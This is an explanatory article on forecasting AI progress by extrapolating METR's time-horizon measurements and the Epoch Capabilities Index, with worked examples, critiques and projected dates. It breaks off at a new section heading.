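# Extrapolating AI Progress Against Human Performance

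## The argument from past progress to machines that outperform people

Extrapolating a trend means measuring how a quantity has changed, assuming that it will keep changing in the same way, and estimating its value at a later date. Demographers do this with populations and engineers with the price of solar panels. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) test how well the best systems of successive years solve problems, draw a curve through the results, and extend it to the level of a skilled person or far beyond. A much-discussed example comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) concludes that if METR's test results carried over to real software work, the trend would lead within five years to AI that could automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

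A forecast like this depends on separate claims about the scale used to measure progress, the curve that progress follows, how test results relate to real work, and which people to compare the machine with, so someone can accept every measurement and still reject the forecast.

### Benchmarks and why they run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI systems. One of the best known, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), appeared in 2020 and covers 57 subjects. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent on MMLU in 2020, against roughly 90 percent for human experts. Its successor GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023. Many leading models then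 scored in the high 80s, within a few points of each other, so the test was hardly useful for comparing them any more. Researchers call such a test saturated.

Saturation makes long forecasts difficult, because a score out of 100 cannot pass 100, and the curve has to flatten near the top however fast the machines are improving. Researchers then write a harder test, but scores on the old and new tests are not comparable. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a commentary on the METR work, gives the example of somebody looking at speech recognition scores in 2013, who might have predicted the 2015 scores but could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016. Nobody can extrapolate scores on the tests that will challenge the systems of 2035, because those tests don't exist yet.

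Kwa and colleagues also point out that some benchmark makers deliberately keep problems that the best models at the time get wrong, which makes machines look worse relative to people than they would on an ordinary sample of problems. Measuring a long trend therefore requires a scale without a ceiling that covers both very easy and very hard problems. METR proposes the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

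### Trend lines on a logarithmic scale

A trend line is the line or curve that runs closest to a set of dated measurements. When a quantity keeps doubling, most of its early growth is too small to see on an ordinary chart. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board holds about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and the whole board holds about 18 million trillion. On an ordinary chart tall enough for the last square, the first fifty squares look like a flat line along the bottom.

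A logarithmic scale cures this. Equal distances up the axis stand for equal multiplications, so that 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Every doubling is then a step of the same height, and the grains of rice form a straight line. In symbols, if a quantity y starts at A and doubles every d months, then after t months

y = A × 2^(t/d), and so log₂ y = log₂ A + t/d.

The right-hand equation describes a straight line with slope 1/d. A straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore means a constant doubling time, and a steeper line means a shorter one. If the points bend upwards, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which is superexponential growth, and if they bend downwards, growth is slowing. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to the logarithm of the time horizon of models from 2019 to early 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months.

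Such charts need careful reading because every ten doublings take up the same space on the page but multiply the quantity by about a thousand. Small errors in the slope also grow over time. Over ten years, a doubling time of seven months multiplies the starting value by about 145,000, while a doubling time of eight months multiplies it by about 33,000.

### Extending a trend and modelling its causes

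A forecaster can extend a trend using only past measurements and the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Modelling the causes takes more work, because the forecaster has to identify what pushed the measurements up (computing power, money, better algorithms), estimate how each will grow, and calculate their combined effect.

Sarma and colleagues note that plain extrapolation has the advantage of resting on observable data, and that several independent trends can be checked against one another. But it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. A causal model makes its assumptions explicit, so others can dispute them, but some of those assumptions concern quantities that nobody knows well. In forecasts that start from the computing power of the brain, a modest change in the estimate of biological efficiency can move the predicted date by decades.

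A forecaster who extends a trend without naming its causes is still relying on those causes to persist. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is an example. Gordon Moore, who first described the pattern, later called it more or less self-fulfilling, because every chip company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve, and the industry planned its technology accordingly. Somebody extending the line in those years would have forecast well without knowing any of this, but they couldn't have told from the line alone when the industry might stop being able to follow it.

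### The argument in five premises

Written out in full, the argument from past progress has five premises.

1. There is a scale that measures problem-solving in human terms. If this is false, the trend line tracks scores on particular tests, and no point on it corresponds to anything a person can do.
2. Progress on that scale has been regular. If this is false, there is no single rate to extend, and the answer depends on which years the forecaster happens to choose.
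3. Progress will continue in the same way for as long as the forecast requires. If this is false, machines stop short of the predicted level or reach it at some other date.
4. A system that stands high on the scale can do the corresponding work. If this is false, machines pass the tests while the work still needs people.
5. The humans whom the machines overtake are the ones who matter for the conclusion drawn. If this is false, the forecast can be right about the machines and wrong about how they compare with the people in question.

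The first three premises yield a date at which some system reaches some level. Premise 4 links that level to an ability to do work, and premise 5 links that ability to a claim about human beings. Moderate doubts about each premise add up quickly. A reader who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a probability of about one third. That figure applies only to the argument. The conclusion could still come true if the argument failed, because machines might outperform people by a route that no past trend captured.

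People who disagree about AI forecasts often dispute different premises, which is one reason they talk past each other. The computer scientist Yann LeCun denies premise 3. As Sarma and colleagues summarise his position, present language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan, and cannot reach human-level intelligence. Second Thoughts accepts that METR found a predictable rate of improvement, but objects to premise 4 because the METR tasks are tidy, isolated projects with clear criteria of success, mostly from software and related fields, where current models are strong. It also gives an earlier example of premise 4 failing. By 2018 language models were beating people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks. More test results of the same sort would not answer that objection, although they might well persuade someone who doubts premise 2.

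None of the five premises is about adoption. A machine may be able to do a job for years before employers reorganise their work around it. Sarma and colleagues cite research on the electrification of American manufacturing, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. They add that software spreads far more easily than electric motors did, so the delay could be shorter for AI.

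### Three human baselines

Premise 5 is the easiest to overlook. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specific group of people, under stated conditions, that researchers compare with a machine's. "Better than humans" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the baseline.

A robot that runs a mile in 3:55 would have beaten the men's world record in 1950, which was just over 4:01. It would lose a top-class race today, because the best milers now run well under 3:50. If today's milers could strap on the robot's motorised legs as a frame, their times would change again, and we couldn't tell from the robot's 3:55 whether it would beat them.

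The 1950 record is a fixed past baseline, meaning performance recorded at one date and not updated as machines improve. Today's runners without the motorised frames are a contemporary unaided baseline, which for AI means people working without AI at the date of the comparison. Today's runners in the frames are a contemporary assisted baseline, which for AI means people at that date working with whatever AI is available.

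The right baseline depends on the question. A fixed past baseline is enough for judging whether a machine can do a piece of work to the standard that people reached in 2025. It is wrong for judging whether people in 2035 will still be able to compete with machines or check their work, since those people will have had ten more years to learn and will be able to use AI. Extrapolations tend to use a fixed past baseline because timing skilled people is slow and expensive, so researchers do it once. Kwa and colleagues rated models from 2019 and models from 2025 against the same set of human times.

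People do change in response to machines, and did so well before language models. Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, prepared for his 1997 match against IBM's computer Deep Blue partly by playing other machines (Moravec 1998, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*), but he still lost.

### How forecasters came to extrapolate AI progress

The early long-range extrapolations tracked computing power and assumed that ability would follow. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, which performs about a million detections of edges and movement ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put it at 100 million MIPS. He then extended a chart of the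 computing power that $1,000 had bought since 1900, a curve that bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, and concluded that home computers would reach the brain's level before 2030. His check against chess was weak. Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov with a thirtieth of the computing power that Moravec ascribed to a brain, and he reconciled the two by supposing that Kasparov's brain was one-thirtieth efficient at chess. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that in 1974 he had set the target a hundred times lower and thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach it in about ten years. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) used estimates of brain and hardware power to argue for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Kurzweil gave premise 3 its boldest form by proposing a law that when one technology exhausts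 its potential, another takes over and exponential growth continues.

Later forecasters asked how much computation it would take to train a capable system, and when somebody could afford it. Sarma and colleagues describe the main examples in a review that language models drafted and the four researchers checked. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Biological Anchors*, took its reference points from the brain, a human lifetime and all of evolution. Its median date for AI that transforms the economy was around 2050, and she moved it to around 2040 two years later. Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The research group Epoch AI dropped the biological comparisons and worked from the measured relation between computation and model performance, which gave a median of about 2033 as of March 2026. These forecasts all start from computation, so the wide spread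 in their dates suggests that the results depend heavily on the choice of method.

All these forecasts extrapolated a trend in an input and assumed how that input would translate into human-level ability. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR measured a trend in ability itself. They rated AI systems by how long a person would need for the same tasks, an idea they credit to a 2023 essay by Richard Ngo. Their tasks take people from one second to thirty hours, a range wide enough to put GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely keep a paragraph coherent, on the same trend line as systems that write complex programs.

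## Measuring problem-solving in units of human time

The time horizon works as a scale only because tasks that take people longer are generally also harder for machines, which was not guaranteed. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation between tasks in average success rate across all the models they tested. If human time and difficulty for machines were unrelated, "a system that can do one-hour tasks" would not describe a particular level of ability, and the first premise of the argument would fail.

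### From timed people to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The original suite had 170. Sixty-six are single steps of a programmer's work that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Another 97 come from a collection named HCAST and take between a minute and thirty hours. They include repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes). The last seven are machine learning research problems from a collection named RE-Bench, and METR rates each at eight hours.

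METR then pays skilled people to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI models, according to METR's web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n completion times. Successful attempts of 30 and 120 minutes give 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 75. The choice of average matters because attempts vary a lot. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that ordinary averages would make the task times about 25% longer.

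Each model then attempts the tasks, running inside software that lets it use tools and issue commands. In the original study, each model attempted every task about eight times. METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, a run succeeds if it reaches the score the timed people were aiming for or, on RE-Bench, the average score people had reached after seven to nine hours.

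The results for one model then go into a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here t is the human time for a task and p is the model's chance of completing it. METR chooses h and β for each model so that the curve fits its results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that the family cannot dominate the result.

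A hypothetical model attempts five tasks eight times each. The tasks take people 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 minutes, and the model succeeds in 7, 6, 4, 2 and 1 of its eight runs. The base-2 logarithms of the task times are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The best-fitting curve has h = 64 minutes and β of about 0.5, and it predicts success rates of 88, 73, 50, 27 and 12 percent. The 50% horizon is therefore 64 minutes. At the 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing that by β gives a little over 2.7 doublings, and halving 64 minutes that many times gives an 80% horizon of between nine and ten minutes. In METR's real data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at almost the same rate.

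A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the length of time for which a system can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

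### The series from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos Preview

Kwa and colleagues measured horizons ranging from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which meant repeating the full calculation 10,000 times, each time on a random selection of task families, tasks and runs from the data, with repeats allowed, to see how much the result varied.

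The slope is more certain than any single point on the line, because an unusually easy selection of tasks raises all the models' horizons together, which shifts the line upwards without making it steeper. METR's first estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was three and a half hours or six and a half.

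In January 2026 METR replaced the suite with Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), which has 228 tasks, and remeasured 14 models. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite, in minutes (95% interval) | Horizon on TH1.1, in minutes (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
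| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the new values lie inside the old intervals, but values fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the line became steeper for recent years.

| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, TH1.1 |
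|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR could not repeat the measurements for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and reused their old values. The other rows show more clearly that a doubling time depends on the suite of tasks as well as the period. With the same technique and largely the same models, the doubling time since 2024 was 20 days shorter after the tasks changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

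The software that runs the tests also matters somewhat. METR changed it at the same time, and ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Those changes, too, are well within the error bars.

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty used in curve fitting to discourage extreme values. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's March 2026 note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Both tables show values from before the correction.

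By then METR had the bigger problem of running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Estimating a horizon requires failures on longer tasks as well as successes on shorter ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. A member of METR's staff writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks rated at more than eight hours. With so few failures, the data could hardly rule out a much longer horizon. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could have been real or a statistical artefact.

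METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already explained that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, and that METR would have to build much longer ones. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. Because that figure is a lower bound, anyone who fits a trend through it as though it were an ordinary estimate is assuming that the model can do no better than the tasks can measure.

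METR's longer suite (TH2) followed on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research, and judge that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The new tasks include more open-ended ones and some with much longer estimated human times than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, while models remained weaker at work that needs judgment.

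The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. This is longer than the 89 days that TH1.1 gave for models since 2024, but the difference doesn't show that progress has slowed, since the change from the first suite to the second had already shortened the estimate by 20 days. By both estimates, horizons have recently doubled about every three to four months, roughly twice as fast as over the whole period since 2019.

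### Whose hours they are

The people METR timed are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years' experience on average, and most of them attended a university in the world's top 100. For the original suite, METR had 807 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the very short tasks, 236 of 249 attempts succeeded. On the longer ones, 286 of 558 did, and METR used only those successes to determine the human times.

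In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the whole result depends on a tiny and biased sample drawn from METR's own peers. He has a point about the level of the horizons, since Kwa concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would have been faster, and calibrating the scale to them would shorten every model's horizon.

Familiarity with a project affects how long a task takes even more than skill does. METR compared how long its own maintainers and outside contractors took to make a small set of real changes to its software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, so a task that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer roughly 3 to 12 minutes. AI performance on those changes matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

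Leaving out the failed attempts has the opposite effect. If somebody gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR's average ignores the attempt. Kwa defends this by saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that counting the failures would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. AI wrote practically all of the code for this reanalysis, but the conclusion agrees with Kwa's view that the slope is much more certain than the level.

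If every estimate of how long a task takes humans is too long by the same factor, every time horizon is too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, this shifts the trend line but leaves its slope, and therefore the doubling time, unchanged. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the doubling time. Suppose the estimates are right for the shortest tasks but double the true time for the longest. METR's tasks span an estimated factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings, so the correct span would be 12.3 doublings. The true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one.

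Over a shorter period, the same error distorts the doubling time more. If the whole error falls within the last six measured doublings, there were really only five, and the true doubling time is 20% longer. The recent figures are exposed to this risk because they depend on long tasks, and METR has timed people on very few of those. In the original suite, researchers had to estimate the human time for 21 tasks. In TH1.1, 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, and only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more have measured times. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with observing that a consistent error on long tasks could distort the estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not confirm or rule out. In that case,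 the ratings for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from public software projects. They got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks with 2024 models. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the project would need. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these estimates understate a contractor's time most on the easy problems, which would exaggerate how much longer the hard problems take and make progress look faster.

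All these ratings also depend on a fixed past baseline, because METR compares models from every year with the same human times. It revised the time estimates of 26 tasks for TH1.1, but it describes its changes to old tasks as mostly fixes to confusing descriptions, exploitable tasks and scoring errors.

If programmers learned to do every task in half the time, a model's 64-minute horizon would fall to 32 minutes, even though the model hadn't changed. A single improvement like this would lower the trend line without changing its slope. If people kept getting faster, the doubling time measured against them would be longer than the published one.

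### Why equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for a machine, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 4 hours to 8. Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, took the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AI systems and let the data decide. In their simpler version the chance of success follows

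log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t).

Each system has its own ability α, but all systems share β and the function f. If f is a straight line, this is a variant that METR had tried in a research note; METR's main formula gives each system its own β. Nguyen and Fithian used this variant as their baseline because it predicted results better than the main formula on nearly every measure. For their own f they used a spline, a smooth curve made of pieces joined end to end, and required only that it never go down as tasks get longer. A more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty, which may lie above or below the curve, and accounts for the tendency of tasks in the same family to be hard or easy together.

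The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that band, a task that takes people ten times as long is barely harder for an AI system.

Where difficulty hardly changes with task length, a small improvement can greatly extend a system's time horizon. For example, a system might complete 50% of three-minute tasks and 46% of thirty-minute tasks. An improvement of four percentage points across that range would move its 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, so it has the same height on METR's chart, but it requires a large gain in ability because the success rate falls steeply over that range.

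A more flexible curve always fits the data it was fitted to at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their versions on held-out tasks. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each version to four groups and predicted results on the fifth. Both versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and for some of these the new horizon lies outside METR's 95% interval. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so a forecast that starts from the horizons of 2026 can keep its starting point.

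Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential. They separately charted the systems' abilities, the α values, rescaled to resemble minutes. These values matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. The straight line in METR's formula averages over the flat band, and the result behaves like a general score for ability on these tasks. The rise in METR's horizons is a sound record of growing ability, but expressing that ability in minutes is doubtful, at least between 2 and 30 minutes.

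The same problem could return with longer tasks, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond one day of human work. Horizons would rise quickly with little improvement in the systems if the curve flattened again, and would stall despite continued improvement if it became unusually steep. A straight-line fit would not reveal either change, so anyone who adds tasks of several days or weeks has to check the shape of the curve again.

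### Joining many tests into one index

The main alternative to the time horizon is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures ability without reference to human time. The research group Epoch AI publishes the index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) sets out the method. Each model gets a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. Like METR's method, the index draws on item response theory, the branch of statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who took different exams. Item response theory estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, from the pattern of results alone.

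In the simplest case of this joining, there are three models, P, Q and R, and two tests, A and B. On test A, P scores 50% and Q scores 73%. On test B, which is harder, Q scores 27% and R scores 50%. P never took test B, and R never took test A. We assume that a model's score on a test is σ(ability − difficulty), where σ is the same S-shaped function as before. P's 50% means its ability equals the difficulty of A, and we can set both to 0. Q's ability is then 1, because σ(1) is 0.73. Q's 27% on B means the difficulty of B is 2, because σ(−1) is 0.27. R scored 50% on B, so its ability is also 2.

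P and R have no test in common, but Q links them, so they now stand on one scale, two units apart. With dozens of models and tests, the results never fit together exactly, so a computer looks for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the scores. A fuller statistical model can give each test its own slope, since some tests separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others.

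This method handles saturation differently from METR's. When the best models reach the top of an old test, researchers can add a harder one, and the series continues as long as some models have taken both. The method doesn't require timing people, so it is far cheaper to extend, but it assumes that one number can sum up a model. That is a fair approximation on METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues found that models tended to complete the same ones, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. Over a broad collection of benchmarks, the assumption has to hold across more kinds of skill, and a model that improves greatly at mathematics but not at all at another skill still receives one score.

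The points on such an index have no inherent meaning. In the example, P's ability of 0 and the size of the unit were both arbitrary choices. If we multiplied every ability and difficulty by 10, added 100, and divided by 10 inside the formula, the three models would score 100, 110 and 120 with exactly the same predictions. We can predict from a 10-point gain how much better a model will do on the tests, but not whether it can now replace an hour of somebody's work or a week of it. Nguyen and Fithian describe this as a tradeoff: Epoch combines many benchmarks but does not tie its scores to an outside quantity that people already understand.

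A forecaster has to map the points to another scale to give them a human meaning. The usual method is to take models with both an index score and a measured time horizon, fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon, and use that line to convert other models' scores. Suppose METR had measured P at 8 minutes, Q at 32 and R at 128. Each unit of ability would then multiply the horizon by four, and a new model with an ability of 4 would have a converted horizon of 2,048 minutes, or about 34 hours.

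Nobody was timed on a 34-hour task to produce that number. The conversion carries over any errors in METR's human times. Beyond the range of METR's measurements, it also assumes that the line stays straight, and the spline gives some reason to doubt this. Forecasters use index scores to extend METR's chart, but Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the results greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Even a perfect conversion would express a model's ability in the working hours of the people METR timed, so it would still be tied to the date when they were timed.

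## How far the trend would reach if it continued

A forecaster who extends the time horizon needs a starting value, a target and a doubling time. If the horizon starts at h hours and doubles every d months, it reaches a target of H hours after

T = d × log₂(H / h) months.

The logarithm counts the doublings between start and target.

The extrapolation starts in mid-April 2026 from METR's figure of 16 hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is 167 hours, a working year about 2,000 and a working life of forty years about 80,000. The table uses three doubling times: 3.6 months, from METR's newest suite; 4 months, a round figure that forecasters often use for recent years; and 7 months, from the whole period since 2019.

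| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Date at 3.6 months a doubling | Date at 4 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | April 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | May 2028 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Working life (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | December 2029 | May 2030 | June 2033 |

At the fastest rate, the horizon would grow from two days of work to a forty-year career in 44 months. The measured record, from GPT-2's two seconds to 16 hours, covers about 15 doublings. Extending the trend to a month of work would add less than a quarter to that number of doublings, and extending it to a forty-year career would nearly double it.

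The number of doublings multiplies any error in the doubling time. If the estimate is one month too short, the projected date is 3.4 months too early for the working month, 7 months too early for the working year and more than a year too early for the working life. Kwa and colleagues gave an interval of 166 to 240 days for their doubling time, which makes the date of the working month uncertain by eight months and that of the working life by two and a half years. The period used to measure the doubling time matters just as much. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025, a difference that also moves the date of the working life by two and a half years.

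An error in the starting value does less harm, because it shifts every date by the same amount. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's idea to a different set of machine learning tasks, estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, while METR estimated 12. That difference of 1.7 doublings shifts the dates by six months at the fastest rate in the table and about a year at the slowest, whether the target is a time horizon of a month or a career.

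Naam reports a newer starting value from Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimated that the best available models were at 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted this figure from Anthropic's internal capability index rather than measuring it with timed tasks. Starting from 35 hours in November 2026, the trend would reach a working month in July 2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or in March 2028 if it is 7 months. These dates are not far from those in the table.

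All the dates in the table are for a 50% chance of success. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls that a low bar and points out that METR's tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. We can use METR's formula to quantify his objection. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of 4 hours at 80%. That is a quarter of its 16-hour horizon at 50%, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so for this model the odds of success equal the 50% horizon divided by the length of the task. Its chance of success would then be 95% (odds of 19 to 1) on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% (odds of 99 to 1) on tasks of about 10 minutes. To complete month-long tasks 99% of the time, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 16,500 hours. That is ten doublings away, which would take until April 2029 at the fastest rate and February 2032 at the slowest.

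The 99% figures are rough. In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, and TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. Kwa also reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program's windows, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If both grow at the same rate, visual computer use would reach any given horizon between 19 months and nearly four years after software does.

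### Published projections

Kwa and colleagues took a time horizon of one working month as their target. Their trend line, if extended, reaches it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They argue that even a large measurement error would not change the forecast much. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the line would reach each target 3.3 doublings later, which is less than two years at 207 days per doubling.

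*Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, quotes METR's two reasons for choosing a one-month horizon. The first is Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for a task would be capable of founding start-ups and making new scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees begin to finish their induction and do valuable work after roughly a month, so a system with that horizon might be able to learn how a company works as a new employee does.

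A METR staff member made a similar projection in *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it reaches a month by the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches a month by the end of 2029. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the faster projection by a few months and the slower one by about a year. The post compares a month-long task to a new hire's first project and advises against extrapolating much further. The staff member expects progress to speed up once AI automates much of AI research, and thinks growth in computing power may hit limits around 2030. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded in November 2026 that AI was already speeding up work at Anthropic, although Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

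The AI Futures Project extended the seven-month line further. It reaches a day in 2028, a week in 2030, a year around 2035 and a human lifetime around 2040. The table above, which uses the same doubling time, reaches a working life in June 2033. Part of the gap arises because the AI Futures Project used the chart for an 80% success rate, which adds two doublings. It also seems to have counted every hour of the calendar. Eighty years contain about 700,000 hours, nearly nine times a working life, which adds another three doublings. Finally, its line began with models of early 2025, and by spring 2026 the best model was about two doublings ahead of where a seven-month trend would have put it. Together these differences account for about four years of the gap. Such projections can therefore differ because they use different success rates or count different kinds of hours, even when the forecasters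 agree.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a date by way of their capability index. The scores of the best models had been rising by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that rate for three years gave a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. Their line for converting scores into horizons is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × score − 4.58).

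For OpenAI o3's score of 2.51, the formula gives a time horizon of 108 minutes, close to the 110 minutes METR measured. The formula explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. If scores rise by 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold each year, doubling about every four months.

For October 2028, Ho and colleagues give a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. A score of 4.4 converts to about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks counting all 24 hours of each day. The published 17 weeks therefore seem to be calendar weeks, and rounding the score by a tenth of a unit would explain the remaining difference. If so, 17 weeks is about 2,860 hours, or 1.4 working years. A horizon of 16 hours in April 2026 that doubled every four months would reach about 2,900 hours by October 2028. This close agreement is weaker support than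 it looks, because the conversion was itself fitted to METR's horizons.

The original *AI 2027* scenario was steeper than any of these. In Naam's reading, its software tasks grow to months long by late 2026 and more than a year long by the end of 2027, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

### What a horizon longer than a career would mean

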